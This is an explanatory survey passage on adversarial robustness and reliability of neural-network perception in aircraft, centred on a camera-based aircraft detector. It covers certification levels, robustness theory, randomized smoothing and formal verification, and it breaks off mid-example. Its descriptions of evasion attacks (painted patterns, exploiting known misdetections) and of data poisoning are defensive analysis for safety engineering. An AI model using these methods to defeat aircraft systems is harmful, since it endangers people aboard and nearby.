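# Adversarial robustness and operational reliability of machine-learned components in aircraft, spacecraft and other safety-critical systems

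## Accidental failure, deliberate attack and learned components

Machine learning produces software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Aircraft and spacecraft makers are interested in it partly because some tasks, such as finding a runway or another aircraft in a camera image, are hard to write rules for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 papers on proposed aerospace uses, nearly three quarters of which concerned flight management or predictive maintenance. It reported that no commercial aircraft yet carried a machine-learned component.

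A machine-learned component can fail because conditions differ from its training examples or because someone attacks it deliberately. In aviation and space, safety engineers deal with accidents and security engineers deal with attacks, and each group has its own standards and committees.

### A camera that looks for other aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean studied one such function together. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds other aircraft with a camera on the nose. It supplements existing collision-avoidance equipment but, unlike that equipment, does not depend on a matching device in the other aircraft.

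The camera takes a 12-megapixel colour image. Ordinary software masks out any part of the host aircraft, adjusts the image to a fixed average and spread of brightness, and cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network (layers of filters whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training) draws boxes around suspected aircraft in each tile and gives each box a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then joins boxes from successive images into tracks. The system sends out a list of tracks about once a second, with the position, size and time to collision for each.

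A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, along with the data processing it needs to run. Here, it consists of the network and the image preparation. It does not include the tracker, which Cima and colleagues deliberately kept free of machine learning to make the safety analysis easier.

Every learned component needs an operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. Here the range includes visual flying weather, times from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, heights of at least 300 feet above the ground, and roll angles of no more than 60 degrees. The operational profile adds the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use, which the ODD does not give. Operational reliability is the probability that the component works correctly under that profile over a stated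 period or number of demands.

### Five ways to miss an aircraft

Visual flying weather permits some haze, so a hazy image can lie inside the ODD and still resemble very little in the training data. Engineers call a difference between the inputs in use and the training data a distribution shift. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness, contrast and texture in each part of the image and checking that the values stay within the expected range. That check would be a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks a component during use and can reject or replace its output. They also warn that the brightness adjustment can give a very dark image the right average brightness without restoring information the camera never recorded.

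An unfamiliar aircraft type on a clear day is harder for a monitor to catch. Suppose an air taxi with eight rotors appears, and the training data contained none. A monitor that checks only altitude, sun position, roll angle, brightness and contrast passes the image, because all of them are within limits. A better monitor would have to compare the image itself with the training data. One tile contains 786,432 numbers, and real aerial photographs fill a small region of the space of possible tiles that nobody can describe exactly. Cima and colleagues accept that any such comparison is a statistical test, with no definite yes or no. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that in so many dimensions every input is far from every other, so "coverage" of the training data is hard to define at all.

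A sensor failure, such as a band of dead pixels across the image, is a physical fault, and engineers have long experience of estimating how often hardware breaks. How the network responds to the damaged image is a separate question. Its confidence value may not drop, because modern networks are often badly calibrated, as Cima and colleagues point out. For example, well under 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence may be correct.

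An attacker could paint a pattern on an aircraft so that the network fails to detect it. This is an evasion attack, in which someone alters the input of a trained model to make its output wrong. The National Academies committee reproduces a well-known case in which an image classifier labeled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the photograph that was too small for a person to see. Each pixel changes only slightly, but across so many pixels the total change is large. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving correct outputs when an attacker chooses the disturbance within stated limits.

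Those limits come from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can calculate an adversarial pattern, while one without a copy has to guess or use a weakness that somebody else has found. That weakness can be an ordinary detection error. Cima and colleagues mention in passing that traffic cones were consistently detected as helicopters. In a safety file, this accidental error is a false alarm to correct, but anyone who wants to distract a pilot could exploit it cheaply by putting out cones.

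The fifth case begins long before the flight, when someone with access to the training images adds pictures of helicopters with a particular logo and labels them "no object". This is data poisoning, tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the test images come from the same store, the tampered network may still score well. A similar error can happen by accident. Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises helicopters by a brand logo because the logo happened to accompany them in the data. An attacker could also tamper with parts of the training process other than the images. The CoDANN II report, in a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), contrasts training with compiling ordinary code, because in training the whole process influences the output, including the software frameworks and the specialised hardware.

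The statistical case for a learned component assumes that the data used in design and the data encountered in flight are both independent samples from the same operational distribution. Flight data can violate this assumption by accident, as with haze and the air taxi, or through a deliberate attack, as with the painted pattern. Design data can violate it through deliberate poisoning or careless collection.

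The tracker relies on the network's misses being independent from one image to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the network misses a given aircraft in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.05 to the fifth power, about 3 in 10 million. A painted pattern that works in one image will probably work in the next, since the paint is still there, so the chance of five misses in a row is then not much smaller than the chance of one. Haze can also cause repeated misses because it persists across images, but an attacker can choose the place, time and target.

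Researchers define these categories differently. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) separate ordinary error on new data from the training distribution, extra error when the distribution changes, and error that an adversary causes. They complain that machine-learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean resistance to adversaries. The Airbus and University of Toulouse survey by Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, uses "adversarial robustness" more broadly, to include noise and sensor malfunction, so a test report with "robust" in its title may not involve an attacker.

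### Hazards, failure conditions and the DAL

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm without anyone intending it. Safety engineers measure risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. US regulators describe a system safety assessment as a structured process for finding the risks in a design and showing that the design meets its safety requirements (Federal Register, 2024). Engineers list the system's functions, ask how each could go wrong, and work out what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it. They call each answer a failure condition and assign it a severity class.

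Cima and colleagues did this for the aircraft detector, both when it advises a pilot and when it feeds a fully autonomous flight control system.

| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
| Detection lost without a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
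| Detection lost without a warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading detection without a warning | Major, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course | Catastrophic |

The network can be identical in both columns. Severity depends on what stands behind it, and an attentive pilot is worth about one class. (The analysis assumes that pilots keep looking out of the window as carefully as before, which is a lot to assume of people who have just received a machine that does it for them.)

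Severity then sets a probability target. On large aeroplanes the ceiling is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours. The legal wording uses no numbers. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), the definitions section of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for large aeroplanes, defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The same rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives one accepted way of showing compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another.

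Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out, but not design mistakes. Software with an error fails whenever it receives the triggering input and only then, and until someone finds the error there is no failure rate to look up. Aviation therefore requires more rigorous development where failure would have worse consequences. The development assurance level (DAL) specifies the rigour required for an aircraft function or item, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that identifies lamps by their electrical behaviour. The same approach serves cabin lighting at DAL D and emergency lighting at DAL A.

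Daedalean published a roadmap that targeted DAL C certification for the aircraft detector in 2023, but this is not evidence that the detector was approved. The public edition of CoDANN II omits the fault tree and the DAL assignment for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how the partners derived the DAL from the severity table.

The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per image and the second describes a subsystem in operation, where a tracker, a second sensor or a pilot can prevent a missed detection from leading to a collision. But anyone claiming credit for these safeguards has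 to show that they do not fail together, and the painted aircraft is a case where detection fails together on successive images.

### Threats, protections and the SAL

A security engineer first asks what an attacker might want from the aircraft detector, for example to hide an aircraft or to make the host aircraft swerve away from one that does not exist. The engineer then asks who has access to the training images, the weights file, the maintenance port or the scene in front of the lens. A threat combines an aim with a way of pursuing it. The engineer traces each threat to its effect on the aircraft, chooses protections that block it or make it difficult, and decides how much proof each protection needs. The security assurance level (SAL) is the rigour required of a protection against deliberate interference with an aircraft system. The certification documents for aircraft security specify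 the procedure.

A DAL is assigned to a function or item, while a SAL is assigned to a protection. The two analyses can share their last step, because failing to detect an aircraft on a collision course is equally dangerous whether haze or paint caused the failure. But they treat likelihood differently. Climate records show how often haze occurs, whereas attacks have no rate per flight hour, and an attacker may use a successful pattern the day after reading about it. Security engineers therefore tend to judge how difficult an attack is, which cannot be converted into a probability such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

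Learned perception can be attacked without bypassing access controls. Signatures, passwords and locked ports are fairly natural protections for the weights and stored training data, but a painted pattern enters as light through a correctly working camera, and the attacker never touches the victim's aircraft. Radio receivers are similarly exposed to false signals, so the problem is not entirely new. With a learned component, however, the attacker does not need to imitate a real aircraft, because any image that produces the wrong output is enough.

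EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications covers safety assessment and information security in separate sections. The security objectives have their own scheme for adjusting effort to risk.

### Why code coverage fails for a neural network

Conventional software assurance relies on tracing requirements to code and code to requirements. For example, to meet the requirement that the aircraft detector suppress its output below 300 feet, a programmer writes a line that sends no tracks if the height is under 300 feet or the camera reports a fault. A reviewer can match that line to the requirement, and any code that matches no requirement must be removed.

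Structural coverage then measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Statement coverage means that every line has run, and branch coverage means that every decision has gone both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, the most demanding of the three, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the line above, three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the height condition true, and one with only the camera fault true. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

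The code that runs the network is short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero and goes on to the next layer. A single image exercises nearly all of this code and, because there are thousands of sums, almost certainly both outcomes of the test for negative numbers. Coverage is therefore practically complete after one image, whether or not the network found the aircraft, and it would hardly change if the trained weights were replaced with random numbers.

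A good detector differs from a useless one only in its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any single weight. Vidot and colleagues treat this loss of traceability as one of the main obstacles to certification, because without traceability a developer cannot demonstrate that the implementation is complete or that it contains no unintended behaviour. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's internal units the tests have activated. This reveals units that no test has reached, but covering a unit does not verify it, because nobody can say what an individual unit ought to do. Testing every combination of units is also infeasible, because 300 units that are each on or off allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

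Mohseni and colleagues cite a review of automotive software safety which found that about 40% of the established methods do not apply to machine-learning models. The rest still matter because the tracker, the image preparation and the code that runs the network are conventional software, and these methods catch ordinary mistakes in them.

Part of the problem arises in the requirements, before any code exists. Vidot and colleagues observe that nobody can describe how a runway looks in every light and weather, so developers collect millions of images and rely on them to complete the requirement. If the images serve as part of the requirement, then poisoning the data changes the requirement, and a test derived from the changed version will be consistent with the change.

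EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show that developers found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, presents it as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. The developer checks the data against the ODD, tests the trained model on images held back from training, and verifies it again on the flight computer. These steps substantially address the problem of haze and partly address that of the unfamiliar air taxi. However, the statistical guarantees still assume that inputs in flight come from the same distribution as the test data, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

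### One body of evidence or two

A manufacturer presents its evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. For the aircraft detector, a reliability claim might be that it misses fewer than one aircraft in some large number of encounters under the operational profile. A security claim might be that an attacker who can paint an aircraft but has no copy of the detector's weights cannot hide the aircraft at a distance where detection matters. Can the same evidence support both claims?

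Tests on a million ordinary images provide considerable evidence about the reliability claim but almost none about the security claim, because the attacker's image may have a probability near zero in ordinary flying. An experiment in which an attacker's pattern succeeds nine times out of ten does not give a failure rate per flight hour, because nobody knows how often anyone will try the attack. Other evidence seems more likely to be useful for both claims. A proof that no disturbance below a certain size changes the output applies to both noise and attacks, and careful records of where each training image came from help to expose both honest labelling mistakes and tampering.

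Where the evidence does not carry over, someone has to be responsible for the gap. Luettig and colleagues remark that the existing safety process assumes "human-designed systems with good intentions". A safety team could reasonably leave the painted aircraft out of its failure analysis because the pattern is deliberate, and a security team could leave it out because nobody broke into a system. Both teams would have followed their own rules, and the detector would still miss the aircraft. It is also unclear whether responsibility for that case lies with the network's developer, the manufacturer that installs it, the operator or the authority that approves it.

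## What theory says about noise and attack

A reliability claim and a security claim about the aircraft detector both concern an average over inputs, but they average different things. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, put the two definitions side by side. Average risk is

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as one tile of the camera image, y is the right answer, and f is the trained network, so f(x) is the network's answer. The loss measures how bad that answer is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over all pairs of x and y, weighted by how often each pair occurs. For an aircraft component, the operational profile gives these weights. With a loss of 0 or 1, average risk is the error rate.

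Adversarial risk is

E[max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of loss(f(x + d), y)]

Here d is a disturbance, a list of changes with one entry for each number in the tile. ‖d‖ is its size and e is the attacker's budget. The "max" means that the attacker sees x and then picks the worst disturbance within the budget. The inputs still come from ordinary flying. Researchers measure size either by the largest change to any single number or by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and a budget means little unless the developer states which measure it uses.

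An attacker may always choose to change nothing, so adversarial risk is never below average risk. An upper limit on adversarial risk is therefore also an upper limit on the error rate in ordinary use. A low average risk, however, does not guarantee a low adversarial risk. Suppose a camera delivers brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and a classifier is right at every whole number and wrong at every half step. Its average risk is 0 because half steps never occur in ordinary use. But an attacker who can shift the recorded value by half a step can make the classifier wrong every time, so its adversarial risk is 1.

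Ordinary networks come close to this extreme. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 93.81% of the unaltered test images, but 0.00% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Much of statistical learning theory deals only with average risk. Vidot and colleagues give the usual form of guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the error rate on all data differs from the error rate on the training set by at most an amount that depends on the model's complexity, the number of examples and δ. Even when such a bound holds, adversarial risk can be anywhere between the error rate and 1.

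### From an error rate to a distance

For classifiers less contrived than the half-step example, the risks from random noise and from attack are linked. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how far the nearest error lies from a clean image, given how often random noise added to that image makes the network fail.

Take an image that the network classifies correctly and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of its n numbers. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, is a flat plane at distance D from the image. Noise parallel to the plane makes no difference. Only the component perpendicular to the plane matters, and with Gaussian noise this component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, however large n is. The network fails when the component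 exceeds D. That has probability Φ(−D/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting this equal to the error rate m and solving for D gives

D = −s·Φ⁻¹(m)

(Φ⁻¹(m) is negative for any error rate below one half, so D is positive.)

For s = 0.1 the distances are:

| Error rate in noise, m | Distance to the boundary, D |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 0.23 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 |
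| 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 |

The last three rates match the limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, although the limits are per flight hour and m is per noisy image. Reducing the network's error rate in noise by a factor of ten million moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.60. Moving it to 1.0 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³.

A typical noise vector has length s√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, that is about 38.8, or 65 times the distance to the boundary (0.60) at an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, only one of which matters, but an attacker can put the whole disturbance into that one. If a disturbance of length 0.60 is spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by about 0.0015, which is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. By comparison, the noise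 that the network handles almost perfectly has a standard deviation of about 25 steps.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. This method repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it moves beyond the allowed distance. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. A network trained to resist attacks deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

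One of their examples shows why the formula shouldn't be used as a guarantee. With noise of standard deviation 0.08, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the flat model puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which a search aimed at "poodle" found an error. But a search that accepted any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. An estimate based on the poodle errors alone would therefore have overstated the safe distance by a factor of about ten.

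Noise tests are more useful for refuting a security claim than for supporting one. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. A noise test takes little compute, whereas computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large networks. It is therefore a practical way to identify suspect defences. However, noise is only one kind of ordinary disturbance, and in the same experiments training against attacks reduced accuracy in fog.

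### Curved boundaries

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, does not assume a flat boundary, but it bounds the distance to the nearest error from a noisy copy of an image rather than from the image itself. If noisy copies hit a set of errors, of any shape, with probability m below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s·Φ⁻¹(m). With a flat boundary, the median distance equals this limit. So if a network fails on 1% of noisy copies at s = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design.

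A clean image can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are, or much closer. Suppose a network is right everywhere inside a sphere of radius 38.96 around a clean 224 by 224 image and wrong everywhere outside. About 1% of noisy copies then fall outside the sphere. A typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, while the clean image is 38.96 from one. A thin spike of errors could instead come within 0.01 of the clean image and have so little volume that a million noisy copies all miss it.

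In poor light, the camera gives the detector noisy images, and the inequality applies directly to these to the extent that the noise is Gaussian. It implies nothing about any particular image taken in good light.

### Does resisting attack cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem in which no network can have both low average risk and low adversarial risk, even with unlimited training data.

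In their problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one matches the sign of y only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

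An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, barely affects the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and the classifier that averages them is right 0.13% of the time.

A more sophisticated classifier faces the same trade-off. When the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1, the label without an attacker is nearly always −1, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and the average of the weak ones is rarely wrong. A classifier must therefore answer −1 on such inputs to exceed 95% accuracy. But an attacker can produce the same kind of input from 95% of the cases whose label is +1, which is 19 times as often as it arises naturally, and then −1 is the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of at most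 δ on unaltered inputs is right at most 19δ of the time under attack. Accuracy of 99% on unaltered inputs therefore limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and 99.9% limits it to 1.9%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that lets the developer adjust the trade-off. The method is based on an identity in which the error rate under attack equals the natural error plus the boundary error. Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), boundary error comes from inputs so close to the decision boundary that a slight disturbance moves them across it. TRADES minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one that rewards accuracy and one that pushes the boundary away from the data. The identity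 does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, since both errors could be zero.

Yang and colleagues argue that on real images they nearly could be. They measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
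| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257, and the Restricted ImageNet figure relies on a similar exclusion. In every row, the classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, which is enough for a simple proof that a classifier can resist the attack. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest example. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

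Constructing this classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, so it shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods, which they say generalise poorly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

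The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues assume a perturbation budget of at least 2η, the full distance between the class means in each weak feature, and their Gaussian classes overlap even without a perturbation. Yang and colleagues assume a budget smaller than half the gap between classes. The disagreement is about which assumption real data satisfy.

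For the aircraft detector, the answer probably varies within the operational design domain. A nearby aircraft in clear air looks very different from empty sky, but at the limit of visibility the difference is a few faint pixels, and the gap between "aircraft" and "no aircraft" shrinks towards zero. The four datasets contain few such images because their makers chose pictures that people could label. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

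### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy differently. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it fundamental in adversarially trained models, based mainly on results for linear models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) claims, more carefully, that on some distributions every robust classifier must have lower accuracy.

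The most general recent result favours the view that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Preetum Nakkiran argued that the two goals conflict because the classifiers are too simple, so Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow a two-class classifier to have a boundary of any shape. They measure how far the decision boundary of the best classifier under attack is from that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible average risk. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most a constant times √e if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times e if it is smooth, where e is the maximum size of the attack. An earlier bound by two of them shrank only as e^(1/(n+2)), where n is the number of inputs. For a 224 by 224 colour image and e = 0.01, that factor is 0.99997, which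 is too close to 1 for the bound to be useful.

Morris and colleagues bound the distance between boundaries, but not the loss of accuracy, because a small shift can misclassify many examples if they lie close to the boundary. The constant also depends on the data and typically grows with the number of input variables. The version of the theorem for finite data needs roughly e^(−2n) examples, which is 10²⁰ for only ten input variables and e = 0.1, so it is impractical for camera images.

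Two other papers prove losses of accuracy in particular models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, for classes that follow Gaussian distributions, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in hard examples is smaller than the largest perturbation the attacker can make. Adding more hard examples to the training set then raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers accuracy under attack. This seems the most worrying of the results for aviation, because developers deliberately collect difficult cases, such as distant aircraft in haze, and doing so could strengthen the reliability claim but weaken the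 security claim.

The mathematics is now largely settled, but nobody has measured the gap between classes in real operational data near the limits of what the sensor can resolve.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise tests on an ordinary network cannot rule out a nearby error, but randomized smoothing changes the network so that they can. Yang and colleagues mention several works that derive robustness guarantees from randomized smoothness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the version described here in 2019.

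The developer can build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common result. Suppose f returns "aircraft" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker shifts x by d, the noisy copies also shift by d. The effect on g depends on how much this shift can reduce p.

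The cloud barely changes when it moves a short distance, so the share cannot fall far. The worst case, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The earlier derivation then applies: the boundary starts at distance s·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and the share falls to one half only when the attacker has moved x that far. So the answer of g cannot change for any disturbance whose Euclidean length is less than

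R = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

With m = 1 − p, this is the formula of Ford and colleagues. For the smoothed classifier it gives a proven minimum distance to an error, whatever the shape of f's boundary and however much the attacker knows about the weights. It was only an estimate for an ordinary network, because a thin spike of errors could reach much closer to the input. Such a spike has little effect on g, which averages f over the noise cloud, because the spike contains almost none of the cloud.

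Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If the network labels all 100,000 noisy copies "aircraft", then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and for s = 0.1 the certified radius is 0.38. Certifying a radius of 0.60 would take about 7 billion copies, all given the same label. Classifying in flight needs fewer copies than certifying, but it still takes considerable computation. A 12-megapixel image makes about 46 tiles, so classifying a thousand copies of each tile would take 46,000 runs of the network per image.

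More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides a distant aircraft that covers only a few pixels. The certificate covers stability and not correctness, so g may be reliably wrong. It also covers only short disturbances. Suppose a painted pattern fills 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5. The disturbance then has length 17.3, about 45 times the certified radius of 0.38. Randomized smoothing can protect against slight tampering with the image data, but it does nothing about the painted aircraft. (Proofs about a particular network's weights can certify other kinds of disturbance, though usually small ones too.)

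### Bounds from the training data alone

Randomized smoothing certifies one input at a time, but a safety case needs a figure that covers all inputs. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) give upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk without using any test data. One of them works at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their real-data example comes from flight tests.

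They mainly study support vector regression, which fits a band around the training points and predicts that the output will fall inside it. A misprediction is a point outside the band. The user defines an adversarial region, the set of places to which an attacker could move a data point. An adversarial misprediction occurs if any part of the region around a point lies outside the band. The user may also train the band on a few shifted copies of each point to make it more robust.

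After training, the user counts the training points whose region sticks out of the band, and adds those with a training copy exactly on the band's edge. The first count measures errors on the training set, and the second measures how tightly training has fitted the band to particular points. Campi and colleagues call the total the adversarial complexity, k. They use k, the number of training points N and a chosen confidence level to calculate lower and upper limits on the true adversarial risk. The risk lies between these limits with at least the chosen confidence, and both limits approach k/N as N grows.

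The flight data come from a remotely piloted, 5.5%-scale airliner model that NASA stalled repeatedly on 16 flights. The task was to predict the lift coefficient from the angles of attack and sideslip. Campi and colleagues used 1,350 points from 12 of the flights for training and set the confidence at 99.99%.

| | Ordinary band | Robust band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width parameter | 0.127 | 0.150 |
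| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Limits on adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Estimate from the other four flights | 7.6% | 1.36% |

Widening the band by 18% cut the upper limit to about a quarter. Campi and colleagues admit that their check against the other four flights is rough. They counted the points outside the band and multiplied by four, hoping that an overestimate and an underestimate would roughly cancel. The region describes how much the data differed between nominally identical flights, so the "attack" is ordinary variation treated as if an adversary had chosen it.

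The guarantee does not require knowing the probability distribution, but it does require the training points to be independent samples from the same distribution as the points the attacker starts from, which rules out most poisoned data. The outputs must not concentrate on exact values, which is harder to ensure when the output is a class label. The user must be able to check whether a whole region lies inside the band. Above all, training must be a convex optimisation problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. Training a neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not cover the aircraft detector. Campi and colleagues expect recent work on non-convex problems to extend it.

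The limits are also far from aviation's targets. With N independent training points, the simplified formula gives an upper limit of about 23/N at 99.99% confidence, even when complexity is zero. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per input would therefore require about 230 million points.

Campi and colleagues also apply the theorem to accidental distribution shift. Suppose the user knows that the inputs in service have moved from the training inputs by at most μ on average (formally, that the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most μ). Then at most a share μ/R of the points can have moved farther than R, and a bound on adversarial risk with budget R covers the rest. The error rate in service is therefore at most that bound plus μ/R.

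They tried this on 500 points from a disk, predicting that new points would fall inside the smallest convex shape around the old ones. For μ = 0.001, the best bound on the error rate was 20.9%. Two deliberately unfavourable shifts produced actual error rates of 7.2% and 11.8%. The bound was less than twice the higher rate, even though it came from an analysis of attacks and these shifts involved no attacker. It requires a trustworthy value of μ, however. A developer might estimate μ for haze from flight images, but it is hard to see how they could do so for an air taxi that did not exist when they collected the data.

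## Formal proofs about neural networks

A formal proof concerns one trained network with fixed weights and involves no probabilities. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, certifies a modified classifier, and the bounds of Campi and colleagues hold only with a chosen confidence. In a verification query, the developer chooses a set of inputs and a requirement on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the requirement.

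A verifier usually looks for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the requirement. If the verifier shows that none exists, the requirement holds for the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tested. The verifier may also run out of time before it finds a counterexample or rules one out.

### Local robustness and functional safety

Suppose the aircraft detector finds an aircraft in a particular tile. The developer can ask whether it still finds the aircraft for every change of at most 0.01 to each of the tile's 786,432 numbers. The input set is a small box around one image, and the requirement is that the answer stays the same. This property is called local robustness, and each image needs a separate query to check it.

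A functional safety query checks a requirement drawn from the system's purpose across a region of flight conditions. For example, a developer can check whether a collision-avoidance network that receives distances, angles and speeds ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. The query covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges. The developer can define this region because each input has a physical meaning. Nobody can define the set of all images that show an aircraft ahead, so proofs about camera networks are mostly local, covering small changes to particular images.

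### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The requirement is y > 0.3.

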